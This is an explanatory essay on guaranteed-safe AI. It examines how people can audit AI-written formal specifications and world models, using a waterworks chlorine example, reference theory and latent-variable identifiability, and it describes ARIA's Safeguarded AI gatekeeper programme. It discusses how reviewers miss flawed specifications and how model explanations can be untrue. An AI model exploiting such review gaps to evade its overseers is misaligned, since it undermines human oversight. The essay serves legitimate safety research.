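Mistakes also persist in standard benchmarks. *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning* (2025) reports that people have found many errors over the years in miniF2F, a popular set of formal mathematics problems. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) corrects both the formal statements and the ordinary-language ones, some of which gave a wrong solution. *The Signal-Coverage Matrix* (2026) found faults in the reference answers of another benchmark, ProofNet#. Two versions of one problem differ only in using "Ring" or "CommRing", so one covers all rings and the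 other covers only rings in which the order of multiplication doesn't matter.

The largest count of errors is in *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a benchmark of mathematical problems in Lean whose maintainers have fixed 291 wrong formalizations. In more than four fifths of these cases, the original text was accurate and explicit, and the error arose in translation, so clear source text is not enough to prevent mistakes. The count doesn't give an error rate, and the errors were found because people kept checking.

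*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) distinguishes autoformalization, which starts from a complete text such as a theorem, from formalizing what a user intends, which the request may not fully express. For example, someone who asks for a program that removes duplicates from the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] might want [1, 2, 3, 4], with one copy of each number, or [1, 3, 4], without any number that occurs twice. Lahiri calls the checking of specifications the central bottleneck, because only the user can determine whether a specification is correct.

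Expert approval doesn't guarantee that an AI-written specification is adequate either. Lahiri describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the common elements of two lists. It required every element of the result to be in both lists and allowed no repeats. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it. An automated test caught the problem. Such tests change a correct answer, for example [2, 3] for the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], to a wrong one and check whether the specification rejects it. A safety specification can have the same gap. For example, "Every tap on the register has at least 0.2 mg/L of chlorine" is true if the register is empty.

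### How well people review

davidad expected doubts about whether people can judge formal statements, and answered some of them under his own post. One reason for his optimism was Google's codebase, where, he wrote, at least three people had reviewed each of several billion lines. This is good evidence that many reviewers can jointly cover a formal text that none of them could read alone. But those reviewers were mostly keeping up with human authors.

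*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026, as AI tools took over most of the coding. In June 2025, management set a target of doubling the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) merged per engineer. By the end of the study period, about 90% of pull requests were labelled as AI-authored, and the load per reviewer had doubled.

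| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The share that people approved without comment stayed at about 50%. So reviewers did at least some of the added work, but more of their reviewing was just clicking "approve".

Code quality did not obviously suffer, since the share of changes that developers later reversed stayed about the same, although He and colleagues point out that this measure misses many defects. It would be even less informative about a world model, because developers reverse a change when the program misbehaves, and a model with a misleading variable name can go on predicting well. The study also covered only one company, chosen partly because it was unusually keen on AI.

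Developers elsewhere describe similar pressure. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of 239 respondents reported more pull requests to review since AI authorship became common in their projects. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that large volumes of AI-written code strain reviewers' attention and lead to shallow or missed reviews, and that developers who submit such code sometimes can't explain the intent behind it. This is a serious problem for model variables, because the obvious way to learn what "residual" means is to ask whoever added it.

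None of these studies tested whether people notice a wrong specification, but *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) did. Its 62 participants saw specifications in signal temporal logic, a formal language for describing how quantities change over time. They judged whether each one would keep an agent out of harm and let it complete its task in a simple game of capture the flag. Their average accuracy was 45%. They tended to accept specifications, so they did better on valid ones than on invalid ones. They were about equally confident whether right or wrong, and those who knew formal methods were especially prone to overconfidence.

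The participants were not professional auditors with weeks to spend on one model, so we can infer little from their accuracy about how well a careful audit would do. Their bias towards accepting specifications is more worrying, because an auditor's main job is to reject bad ones. If an AI system produces mostly valid specifications, reviewers will have even more reason to expect the next one to be valid.

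### Helping reviewers find mistakes

People seem to judge examples much better than formulas. TiCoder, a system that Lahiri helped develop, generates several programs for the same request, looks for inputs on which they disagree, and asks the user about those inputs. When a user wants the shared elements of two lists, TiCoder might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. If the user says no, it discards the programs that keep duplicates. In a study of 15 professional developers, participants correctly evaluated AI-written code 84% of the time with TiCoder, up from 40% without it. The study was small and used short problems, but the improvement was large given that users only had to answer a few yes-or-no questions.

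The plans for guaranteed-safe AI include similar ideas. davidad wanted some modellers to search for events that the formal model allows but that people would find very surprising. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI systems could generate cases in which two candidate specifications differ. For the waterworks, such a system might find a case with 0.05 mg/L of free chlorine and 2 mg/L of monochloramine that the model classifies as acceptable. A chemist who saw those concentrations would object immediately, but one who saw only "C = 2.05, acceptable" would see nothing wrong, because that description uses the model's own misleading terms. Reviewers therefore need to see examples in some other form, such as the result of a separate laboratory test.

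Back-translation has a similar weakness. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026), an AI system turns a rule into formal language, translates it back into ordinary language and formalizes it again. An automatic tool then checks whether the two formal versions are equivalent. Rules that failed this check showed 1.4 to 2.5 times as much change in meaning as rules that passed, so the check is informative but far from conclusive. *FormalRx* (2026) warns that back-translation can hide the original error. If a variable called "free_chlorine" actually contains total chlorine, an AI system will probably translate it as "free chlorine" and then formalize that as the same variable, and the two versions will match. Replacing the names with meaningless symbols first, as McDermott recommended, would make the test harder to pass by accident. davidad cautions that reading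 a language model's explanation can't replace understanding the formal text, since such explanations are often untrue.

A second author can also formalize the same text without seeing the first version. If each author misreads 19% of statements and their errors are independent, both will be wrong about only 3.6%, and comparing the versions should expose most of the other mistakes. Two language models trained on similar text are unlikely to make independent errors. A chemist would be a better second author, at least for the variables in the safety specification, because the chemist can write down how to measure free chlorine before looking at the AI system's definition.

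Provers can also help find mistakes in a specification. The maintainers of *Formal Conjectures* regularly run AI systems on their problems, and an unexpected solution sometimes reveals that a statement was wrong. Engineers could similarly use a prover to check whether a controller that shuts off the town's water would satisfy the specification. If it would, the specification probably lacks a requirement that the taps work. This check catches specifications that are far too weak, but not one that applies a sensible limit to the wrong kind of chlorine.

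All these methods still take some human time, though much less than reading every line. Suppose a waterworks model has 300 variables, and a chemist spends a minute judging each of ten examples per variable. That takes 50 hours. If every extension changes a quarter of the model, as new levels did in OPINE-World, the chemist needs another 12.5 hours each time. One chemist could keep up with weekly extensions, but if an AI system extended the model every day, the checking would require more than one full-time chemist.

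## Whether a variable's structural role fixes its meaning

A chemist can judge examples of "free_chlorine" because chemists already use the term. AI systems that invent their own variables, as OPINE-World did in its games, may add some that match no familiar word. Suppose an AI system adds a variable called G7 to the waterworks model, with three equations but no definition. Under these equations, G7 rises by as much as the free chlorine F falls when the waterworks adds ammonia, G7 then decays by about 1% an hour, and the probe's reading is R = F + 0.1·G7.

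Most chemists would guess that G7 is chloramine. McDermott's renaming test would remove every name, but here F, R and the ammonia variable keep their names. The question is whether G7's structural role, meaning its place in the equations, determines what it stands for.

### Defining a variable by its role

The view that it is enough goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey. He replaced the new terms of a theory with variables and claimed only that something or other fits them. The result is called a Ramsey sentence. For G7 it would be:

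There is a quantity x such that x rises by as much as F falls when the waterworks adds ammonia, x then decays by about 1% an hour, and R = F + 0.1x.

This sentence has the same consequences for F and R as the original equations, but it doesn't mention G7. David Lewis turned the idea into a method of definition in *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970). On his account, G7 is the one quantity that plays the role described. The old terms, meaning any that people understood before the new theory, keep their established meanings. They don't have to describe something observable, so "ammonia", "pipe" and "ill" all qualify.

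Lewis's definition works only if exactly one thing fits. If nothing fits, the term names nothing, as with "phlogiston", the substance chemists once thought burning released. Lewis allowed that a term might instead name whatever comes closest to fitting. A practical model needs this allowance because its numbers are never exactly right.

If several things fit, Lewis again held that the term names nothing, since any choice among them would be arbitrary. This could happen to G7. Ammonia can produce more than one chloramine, and monochloramine alone may fit the equations about as well as all the chloramines together. In *Putnam's Paradox*, Lewis (1984) took the more lenient view that the term would refer equally to both. Adding equations could narrow the choice, but any of them might be wrong, so adding them also makes it more likely that nothing fits.

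A chemist can often infer what one new variable means from its role when most of the other variables are familiar. This is harder when an AI system has invented most of the variables, because few familiar ones are left to constrain what the rest mean.

### Newman's objection

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell argued that people can know only the structure of the world beyond their perceptions. The mathematician Max Newman replied in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928) that this would leave almost nothing to know. Two systems have the same structure, Newman explains, if we can pair off their members so that whenever two members of one system are related, so are their partners in the other. For example, a diagram with a dot for each person and a line for each acquaintance has the same structure as the group of people, although dots are nothing like people.

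His objection then runs as follows:

1. If people know only the structure of the world, all they know is that *some* relation gives the world a certain structure W. They know nothing else about the relation.
2. In logic, any set of pairs counts as a relation.
3. So if there are enough things, somebody can always choose pairs that form W, whatever the things are.
4. The claim that some relation gives the world the structure W is therefore true of any collection of the right size, and tells people nothing about the world except how many things it contains.

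Let W be the structure in which one member is linked to each of three others. A pump, the moon, a sparrow and a teaspoon have structure W under the relation consisting of the pairs (pump, moon), (pump, sparrow) and (pump, teaspoon).

Russell could object that this relation is fictitious, not real. Newman considered that reply and defined a fictitious relation as one whose only property is that it holds between the things it holds between. But real relations that link the right pairs are also easy to find. If we call the pump *a* and the other things α, β and γ, the relation "denoted by letters of different alphabets" links exactly those pairs. Russell would have to exclude it as unimportant, and Newman saw no way to compare the importance of relations about which nothing else is known. He concluded that people need direct knowledge of at least one relation, such as the causal proximity of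 neighbouring events.

The same trick works for quantities. Suppose a model describes something that starts at 2 and falls by about 5% an hour. This might be chlorine, but a clock that also shows the date fits too if we assign 2 to noon on Monday, 1.90 to one o'clock, 1.81 to two o'clock, and so on. The equation is true of this quantity for as long as the clock runs.

Ramsey sentences have more content than this because they keep the old terms. In 1985 the philosophers William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman extended the objection to Ramsey sentences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism*, they showed that if a theory is consistent, all its observable consequences are true, and the world contains enough things, then its Ramsey sentence is true. *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism* (2013) notes that Ramsey sentences are commonly misread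 as stating only how many things there are, when they also include the theory's observable consequences.

Suppose the measured values of F and R are the only things fixed in the waterworks model. Then saying that some quantity plays the role of G7 adds almost nothing to saying that the model predicts F and R correctly. Replaying past measurements can confirm the predictions, but G7 could still be as artificial as the quantity read off the clock.

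One reply is to hold the meanings of more words fixed, including words such as "milligrams per litre" that apply to both observed and unobserved things. If G7 has to be the concentration of a dissolved substance, no function of the clock qualifies. Lewis used a similar argument in 1970 against John Winnie's proof that a theory always fits more than one set of things. In the proof, a word such as "bigger than" can change its meaning when it applies to unobserved things, and Lewis saw no reason to allow that. Demopoulos disputes that holding such words fixed gives a Ramsey sentence more than observational content. The reply still seems good enough for a waterworks, since engineers have no reason to let "milligrams per litre" mean something different for G7. But it relies on words whose meaning does not come from the equations.

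### Putnam's argument

Putnam (1980), in *Models and Reality*, argued that even a perfect theory would not rule out such tricks. Such a theory would be consistent and agree with every observation anyone will ever make. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a consistent theory in first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", has at least one interpretation that makes it true. An interpretation here is a collection of things together with a referent for each term.

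Putnam then replaces the items that correspond to observable things with those things themselves. The new interpretation makes the whole theory true and agrees with every observation, but the theory's other terms may refer to almost anything. For an infinite world, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* adds a step that uses the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem to get an interpretation with exactly as many things as the world contains. If only theory and observation determine what words refer to, this interpretation is as good as any other, so a perfect theory cannot be false.

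Lewis noted that the argument hardly needs these theorems, and that Newman had anticipated it. Relabeling things consistently is enough. "Free chlorine decays faster than chloramine" remains true if "free chlorine" refers to chloramine, "chloramine" refers to free chlorine, and "decays faster than" means "decays more slowly than". If we reinterpret every other word to match, no sentence in the model changes from true to false. Putnam's own example swaps cats and dogs.

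The obvious answer is that "free chlorine" refers to whatever causes certain readings. Putnam called this "just adding more theory", because the word "causes" can be reinterpreted like any other. Lewis replied that this misunderstands the requirement. The referent must actually cause the readings, and it isn't enough for the sentence about causes to be true under some interpretation. A sceptic can keep asking what "causes" means without ever losing the debate, but that doesn't make the answer wrong.

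Putnam and Lewis are each right about part of the waterworks example. If an engineer adds the equation "C equals the free chlorine at the tap", the verifier has one more formula, and Putnam's argument applies to it as much as to the others. Moving the probe from the plant to the tap, however, changes what C's value depends on, regardless of the formulas, and whether Lewis's requirement is met depends on physical facts of this kind.

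Putnam rejected the idea that people could fully know how to use a language that still lacked an interpretation, so he did not conclude that words refer to nothing. In his view, people understand a statement by knowing how to verify it. G7 would then need a procedure, such as a laboratory test, and anyone who could carry it out would know what G7 meant. Putnam had in mind an evolving network of procedures, so if one test was faulty, such as a colour test that counts chloramine as chlorine, another could correct it.

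### What the replies would require of a safety model

Lewis's own solution was that some things are better candidates for reference than others because they are more natural. He could refer to the combination of the coffee in his cup, the ink in his sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe, but a word is unlikely to mean anything so miscellaneous. The most natural properties are those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge. Any other property is less natural the longer its definition in terms of these. The right interpretation best balances choosing natural referents against making the theory true.

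To apply this to G7, the engineers would need a list of basic properties and a way to measure a definition's length. Drobňák argues that comparisons of naturalness work properly only if all candidates are defined in the same fundamental terms. A Level 4 world model, with its proof of soundness relative to physics, might supply such terms. The comparison would rule out the quantity based on the clock. It would do little to separate monochloramine from all the chloramines, or free chlorine from total chlorine, because the definitions in each pair are similar in length.

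The most natural interpretation of a variable can even be the wrong one. The federal limit on trihalomethanes applies to the sum of four compounds, a grouping more useful to regulators than to physicists. A specification has to refer to that sum, even though it is an unnatural quantity.

A causal requirement would mean that a variable refers to something only if a physical path runs from that thing to the variable's value, and people would have to document and protect that path. By this standard, C stands for the chlorine at the treatment plant if the contractor fitted the sensor there. But C's value also depends on the current in the probe and the voltage in the cable, so somebody has to choose which link in the chain counts as the referent. Putnam mentions a similar difficulty, that the main cause of people's beliefs about electrons may well be textbooks. G7 is a harder case because it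 has no sensor, and the software calculates its value from other variables.

The most practical reply is to anchor some variables by measurement and let structural roles determine the rest. This resembles Lewis's use of old terms and Newman's demand for one directly known relation. Each anchored variable needs a test people can carry out without the model. How much remains undetermined depends on how far someone could change the other variables without changing anything measured. In some models, this can be calculated exactly.

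### Rotating hidden causes

Statisticians call a variable latent if they infer it from measurements instead of measuring it directly. One standard model is

x = Az.

Here x is a list of sensor readings, z a list of latent variables, and A a matrix that gives the effect of each latent variable on each reading. Suppose the latent variables are independent and standard normal, which means they follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. For any rotation R, the transpose Rᵀ undoes the rotation, so

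x = Az = (ARᵀ)(Rz).

The rotated variables Rz are also independent and standard normal, so the matrix ARᵀ with the variables Rz predicts exactly the same data as A with z.

A rotation by 45 degrees shows what this means. Let x₁ and x₂ be the deviations of the chlorine from its usual level at a northern and a southern tap, in convenient units. In the first model, each tap has its own hidden cause:

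x₁ = 2z₁ and x₂ = z₂.

The rotated variables are w₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and w₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2. In terms of these,

x₁ = 1.41w₁ + 1.41w₂ and x₂ = −0.71w₁ + 0.71w₂.

Now both hidden causes affect both taps. In each model, x₁ has variance 4, x₂ has variance 1, and the two are uncorrelated. Since normal distributions with the same means, variances and correlations are identical, even unlimited data would not favour one model over the other.

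The choice of model can matter for safety. Suppose the specification requires that no hidden cause exceed 2. If z₁ is 2.2 and z₂ is 0, the state of the waterworks violates the specification under the first model. The same state satisfies it under the second model, where w₁ and w₂ are both about 1.56.

Psychologists have long used models of this kind to look for factors such as verbal ability behind test scores. *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) quotes the statistician Brian Everitt, who in 1984 criticized researchers for naming their factors and then treating them as real. Everitt argued that a latent variable contains nothing beyond the observations and what the model specifies, though he thought it could still help a scientist who already had a theory for it to represent. His complaint resembles McDermott's about wishful mnemonics,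 but for these models we have a precise list of the alternatives that a name hides.

The list is much shorter than Newman's because the model is limited to linear equations and independent normal variables. If the equations can take any form, the list grows again. For example, rotating each point (z₁, z₂) by an angle that depends on its distance from the origin still gives a pair of independent standard normal variables, but each is now a nonlinear function of the original two.

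### Assumptions and experiments that remove the ambiguity

Rotations are undetectable here only because the variables are normal. Suppose instead that each hidden cause is a valve that is open (+1) or shut (−1), independently and with equal probability. After a 45-degree rotation, one of w₁ and w₂ is always 0 and the other is 1.41 or −1.41. The rotated variables are not independent, so engineers who know that the causes are independent can reject them. Independent component analysis, a widely used statistical method, relies on this effect. If the latent variables are independent and at most one is normal, the data determine them except for their order, signs and units.

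A change in conditions can also help. Suppose the hidden causes are normally distributed and remain independent all year, but in summer the variance of z₁ rises from 1 to 4 while that of z₂ stays at 1. Then w₁ and w₂ each have a summer variance of 2.5 and a correlation of 0.6, which shows that they are mixtures. If both variances had risen by the same factor, the change would not have shown this. Similar theorems cover some nonlinear models when conditions vary enough, but they usually do not determine the scale of each variable, so a variable might be the thickness of a deposit or the square of its thickness.

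Both methods assume that the causes are independent, but real causes often aren't. A hot day, for example, makes people use more water and also makes chlorine decay faster. Engineers can also learn from experiments. Suppose they know that opening a hydrant raises one hidden cause by one unit and leaves the other unchanged, and the readings then shift by (2, 0). In the first model only z₁ has changed, but in the second w₁ and w₂ have both risen by 0.71, so the second model must be wrong. With ten independent normal causes, engineers need nine such experiments, each on a different cause. After three, the other seven causes can still be rotated among themselves.

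A small push is not always enough when one hidden cause influences another. Suppose T is the temperature in the buried pipes, B is the bacterial film on their walls, and both speed up the decay of chlorine. Let x be the extra decay, with all quantities in convenient units:

x = 0.2T + 0.5B, where B = 0.6T + e.

Here e is the part of the film that temperature doesn't explain. The same data also fit

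x = 0.5T + 0.5e.

In both models, warming the water by one unit raises x by 0.5, and so does adding a unit of film. An AI system could therefore use the second model and call e "film". On a warm day with T = 5 and e = 1, the actual film is 4 but the variable called "film" is 1, so a limit of 3 would wrongly appear to be satisfied.

To find the mistake, the engineers have to break the link between temperature and film, for example by scrubbing the pipes often enough to keep the film constant. A one-unit rise in temperature then adds only 0.2 to the decay, whereas the second model predicts 0.5 if its variable is the film.

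The table summarizes these results for linear models with at least as many independent sensor readings as hidden causes.

| What engineers know or do | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| The causes are independent and normal | Any rotation |
| The causes are independent and at most one is normal | Order, signs and units |
| The causes are independent, and their variances change by different factors between seasons | Order, signs and units |
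| They push each cause separately, but some causes influence others | Whether a variable is a cause or a mixture of it with causes upstream |
| They hold each cause at a fixed level in turn | Signs and units, and the order if nobody knows which experiment affected which cause |

The experiments help only if the engineers know what they changed. "The hydrant affects only one cause" and "scrubbing fixes the film" are statements in familiar terms, and people have to check them at the pipes. Like the directly known relation that Newman asked for, these statements supply meaning that structure alone does not.

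### Natural latents

Another approach is to look for variables that any good model would have to contain in some form. The underlying idea, known in AI safety as the natural abstraction hypothesis, is that many different minds in the same environment will settle on roughly the same concepts. If so, an AI system's model should contain something close to human concepts even if nobody told it to use them.

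Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a theorem about when this has to happen. Two agents, Alice and Bob, each have a probabilistic model with its own latent variables. Their models agree about the probabilities of two sets of observations, X₁ and X₂. A latent variable Λ is natural if it satisfies two conditions:

- Mediation. Once Λ is known, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so Λ accounts for everything they have in common.
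- Redundancy. X₁ alone is enough to determine Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas in a closed container is a good approximate example. Measuring any sizeable part of the gas gives the temperature, and once it is known, the detailed motions in two distant parts are nearly independent.

The theorem assumes that Alice's and Bob's latent variables both satisfy mediation. Alice can then be certain that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is, if and only if hers is natural. The "if" part holds because X₁ and X₂ each determine Alice's variable, so they have it in common. Bob's variable accounts for everything they have in common, so it must determine Alice's. For the "only if" part, Bob could use X₁ as his latent variable, since X₁ and X₂ are independent once X₁ is known. Alice's variable must then be a function of X₁, and by the same reasoning also of X₂, which is the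 redundancy condition. If both latent variables are natural, each determines the other.

At the waterworks, X₁ and X₂ could be large batches of samples from the two ends of a well-mixed tank, in which the laboratory measures free chlorine F and monochloramine M separately. Either batch gives the tank's concentrations to within, say, 0.1 mg/L, and any other differences between samples are due to chance. The pair (F, M) is then approximately natural. If an AI system's model predicts the same results and its hidden variables explain what the batches have in common, those variables must contain enough information to calculate F and M, even if nobody can recognise them. But if the laboratory measures only R = F + 0.1M, neither batch determines F, and the guarantee no longer holds.

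The theorem doesn't help with the rotated causes. The readings at the two taps have nothing in common, and neither z₁ nor w₁ can be calculated from x₁ alone and also from x₂ alone. The readings' only natural latent is a constant, which contains no information. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that interesting natural latents don't always exist.

Wentworth and Lorell also extend the result to approximate cases, which matter more in practice. They measure errors as entropy, in bits, where 0 means that one variable fully determines another and 1 is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If mediation fails by at most ε₁ and redundancy by at most ε₂, the uncertainty left in Alice's variable once Bob's is known is at most ε₁ + 2ε₂. In their example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000, and the variable is which side came up more often in the first batch. The second batch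 nearly always gives the same answer, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits, so knowing the coin's bias must leave at most about 0.12 bits. The bounds get worse as the number of separate observations grows, so they recommend grouping observations into a few large batches.

This calculation is the only quantitative test in *Natural Latents*. The other examples are informal, and none involves a trained AI system. Wentworth and Lorell cite evidence that concepts converge in practice. Babies learn new words from a few examples, researchers have found what appear to be human concepts inside neural networks, and engineers can successfully merge some separately trained networks. This evidence fits the natural abstraction hypothesis, but it doesn't show that the variables involved satisfy mediation and redundancy, or that an AI system's concept of harm would match ours.

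The theorem also guarantees only that a translation exists. Somebody still has to find it, and Wentworth and Lorell agree that matching words to latent variables is hard. A translation learned from labelled samples might fail under new conditions, which is the problem ARC's reporter was meant to overcome.

Wentworth and Lorell hope that natural latents could also make concepts survive a change of theory. If a later theory makes the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and its new variables explain everything the two have in common, the old concept must be a function of those variables. This would be a partial remedy for ontological crises, and may well work for a concept like temperature. It would not have helped the waterworks when it began to add ammonia, because the old model made no settled predictions about water in which free and total chlorine differ, so the old concept of "chlorine"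 could become either one.

### What experiments leave open

An experiment could have shown in advance whether C tracks free or total chlorine, which decades of old records could not. Suppose a chemist adds ammonia to a sample containing about 2 mg/L of chlorine. The free chlorine falls to 0.05 mg/L, while the total stays close to 2. If the system's value for C also stays close to 2, C tracks the total. But only the regulator can tell the engineers which of the two the limit was meant for.

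If two substances rise and fall together under every treatment the engineers can apply, no available experiment will show which of them G7 represents. Other experiments are possible but unethical, such as poisoning people to find out whether a variable called "harmed" responds to poisoning. Testing that variable on past cases instead brings back the weaknesses of observational data.

No experiment can rule out Putnam's reinterpretations, because his argument already allows for the observable results of all possible actions. They matter little for a specification that mentions only anchored variables, since all the interpretations agree on what people would measure. For the same reason, the engineers could leave G7 undefined if the specification doesn't mention it and the model uses it only to predict the chlorine at the taps.

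But they would be taking a risk. An AI system that modelled Washington's pipes might have introduced a variable, G8, to account for the disinfectant that corrosion uses up. G8 would have risen after the switch to chloramine. The system's predictions for disinfectant could have been excellent, and the specification would not have mentioned G8. Nobody would have thought to limit G8 without first learning that it represented lead.

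## How ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme tries to make models auditable

A variable like G8 looks harmless until someone asks what it represents. The British research agency ARIA is funding tools that should make people more likely to ask. Its Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024 and has a budget of £59 million. It may be the largest attempt so far to put guaranteed-safe AI into practice, although ARIA doesn't claim this.

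### From a gatekeeper to a toolkit

Dalrymple, the programme's first director, planned in his 2024 thesis to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that works out the consequences of another AI agent's actions and lets the agent operate only within agreed limits. Developers would adapt large AI models for three jobs: helping people write the world model and the specification, searching for proofs, and controlling the actual task in a way that is easy to verify. By the end of the programme, a gatekeeper was supposed to outperform existing methods in at least one narrow domain, such as balancing an electricity grid.

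The demonstration also had a political purpose. Dalrymple described rival AI developers as players in a game who choose whether to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. He estimated that they expected this approach to take 30 years of research and to yield 3% of what unconstrained AI would earn in the meantime, so none of them found an agreement attractive. If a successful programme convinced them that 13 years and 6% were realistic, cooperating would become a rational option in his model.

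Nora Ammann has since replaced him as director, and he is now a technical adviser. Her version 2.0 of the thesis, from May 2026, keeps the mathematics but changes much of the plan around it.

| | 2024 thesis | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Show that a gatekeeper works and build a consensus behind it | Make formal modelling and verification much faster and more widely usable |
| Machine learning | £18 million to adapt AI models | Cancelled, with the money moved to tooling |
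| First applications | Physical systems such as electricity grids | Cybersecurity |
| Who writes the models | AI "copilots" under expert supervision | Fleets of AI agents, which small human teams steer and audit |

ARIA explained the first of these changes in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview with Dalrymple from November 28, 2025. He said every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. ARIA had intended to give the £18 million to a single organisation, but he now expected ordinary AI models to acquire many of the same abilities without it. He also thought ARIA would probably have rejected all the applicants.

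The interview doesn't mention the gatekeeper consensus. Ammann writes only that a timely international consensus "has become less likely". ARIA explains more on its programme page, where it says that rapid progress had falsified the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. This is a good reason to change course, because a gatekeeper offers no protection from people who run a dangerous AI without one. It makes more sense to strengthen the software that such people might attack.

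ARIA also dropped the second phase of its work on physical systems but is letting the first-phase projects finish. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that there were nine teams in the first phase. The whole programme is due to end in late 2027.

### One diagram with three meanings

Both versions of the thesis promise a modelling language with a formal semantics. In everyday English, a word's semantics is its meaning, including what it refers to. In logic and computer science, a semantics is a rule that assigns a mathematical object to each expression or diagram. A language can have a perfect semantics in this second sense even if no one has established what its variables refer to.

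The difference is easiest to see in a small model, such as one a user could draw in CatColab, a free browser tool from the Topos Institute. The Institute develops applications of category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how structures relate and combine. *Introducing CatColab* (Topos Institute, 2024) announced the first version. According to *CatColab* (Patterson, 2024), the aim is to let people build such models without training in category theory. Version 2.0 of the thesis lists CatColab as further reading, and ARIA funds a theory project at Topos's British branch.

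One kind of diagram in CatColab is the Petri net. It has places, which hold amounts of something, and transitions, which use up the contents of some places and add to others. When the waterworks adds ammonia, free chlorine (F) and ammonia (N) combine into monochloramine (M). The net has three places and one transition:

F + N → M

This diagram doesn't predict anything until we give it a semantics, and at least three are in common use. Suppose there is one molecule each of F and N, and they react at a rate of 1 per minute. The table shows what each semantics predicts for one minute later.

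| Semantics | What the diagram becomes | After one minute |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | A list of possible steps | Either nothing has changed or one M has replaced F and N |
| Markov process | Random steps with fixed rates | A 37% chance that nothing has changed |
| Differential equations | Amounts that change smoothly | 0.5 of each of F, N and M |

The last row uses the law of mass action, which makes the speed of a reaction proportional to the product of the amounts of the reactants, so dF/dt = −kFN. This equation allows fractions of a molecule, which can't exist, but for the enormous number of molecules in a glass of water, the second and third rows give practically the same answer. Their answers differ for the first few cases of an epidemic, so people who use the same diagram with different semantics can disagree without noticing.

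Dalrymple wanted one framework that could represent all three readings, along with hybrid systems, probabilistic programs and many other kinds of model. This framework, his meta-ontology, would provide rules for writing models instead of a fixed list of the things in the world. Existing frameworks, such as differential equations and the Semantic Web (a framework for linking data), each cover only part of what he wants. Ammann compares the ambition to Edgar Codd's 1970 relational model, which most databases still use.

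### What happens when people join two models

A common semantics is most useful when people combine models. Suppose a second team has drawn a net for the pipes, in which free chlorine disappears at a rate d. Joining the two nets at F adds their effects:

dF/dt = −kFN − dF.

More generally, let ⟦A⟧ be the mathematical meaning of a diagram A. A compositional semantics satisfies

⟦A joined to B⟧ = ⟦A⟧ combined with ⟦B⟧,

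where "combined" is a fixed operation, here adding the rates for shared places. Each team can then work separately and still know exactly what the joined equations will be.

The semantics also has to specify how ordinary chance combines with Knightian uncertainty, because the order of two lines in a model can then affect the result. Suppose that on a bad day either the northern or the southern pump fails, with equal probability. Demand peaks in one of the two districts, and the engineers have no idea which. Taps run dry if the peak and the failure are in the same district. If the model draws the failed pump first and then assumes the worst about demand, the probability of dry taps is 100%, because the worst case puts the peak in whichever district lost its pump. If the order is reversed, the probability is 50%. The appendix to Dalrymple's thesis leaves open whether a version of the mathematics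 can avoid this dependence on order. Unless one is found, an auditor has to know which order the modellers intended.

Guarantees are also harder to combine than equations. Suppose each of two dosing stations adds at most 3 mg/L of chlorine. Either one alone would keep the level below 4 mg/L, but if both are on the same pipe, it could reach 6 mg/L. One remedy is assume-guarantee reasoning, in which each part's guarantee holds only under a stated condition. The second station's guarantee is that chlorine stays below 4 mg/L if the incoming water has less than 1 mg/L. The first station's guarantee allows up to 3 mg/L, so it clearly doesn't ensure that condition. Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, who each lead one of ARIA's theory projects, published a paper in April 2026 that applies this kind of reasoning to proofs that a system is stable.

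None of this determines whether the two teams mean the same thing by "chlorine". Suppose the pipe team meant total chlorine, including chloramine, but somebody joined its net to F because both places had the same label. If the water starts with two units each of chlorine and ammonia, and we ignore decay, the joined model predicts that the reaction will use up all the "chlorine". The water would still contain two units of total chlorine, all in the form of chloramine. A controller that added two units to make up for the predicted loss would double the total.

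The semantics here correctly specified what joining two places means, but a person or an AI agent had to choose which places to join.

### Tools for finding assumptions

Once a machine has checked a proof, nobody has to read it, however long it is, but people still have to read the assumptions it relies on. In Ammann's words, the trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". She wants auditing tools to show people edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, and oversight tools to let them trace where a particular choice came from.

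Such tools could well have caught the faulty join. One tool could have shown a chemist the predicted state after the ammonia dose, with no chlorine, and prompted the chemist to say what a test for total chlorine would show. Another could have listed "the two places labelled chlorine are the same quantity" as an assumption that needed approval. The chemist would also have known whom to ask if there had been a record of who joined the nets and on what evidence.

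ARIA also wants a database that rejects some mistakes automatically. It would store models as structured objects instead of text, and when two versions conflict, it would identify the constraint they violate. If the engineers had recorded that adding ammonia leaves the total chlorine unchanged, and had labelled the pipe team's variable as a total, the database could have rejected the join. But an engineer who knew to record both facts would probably not have made the mistake.

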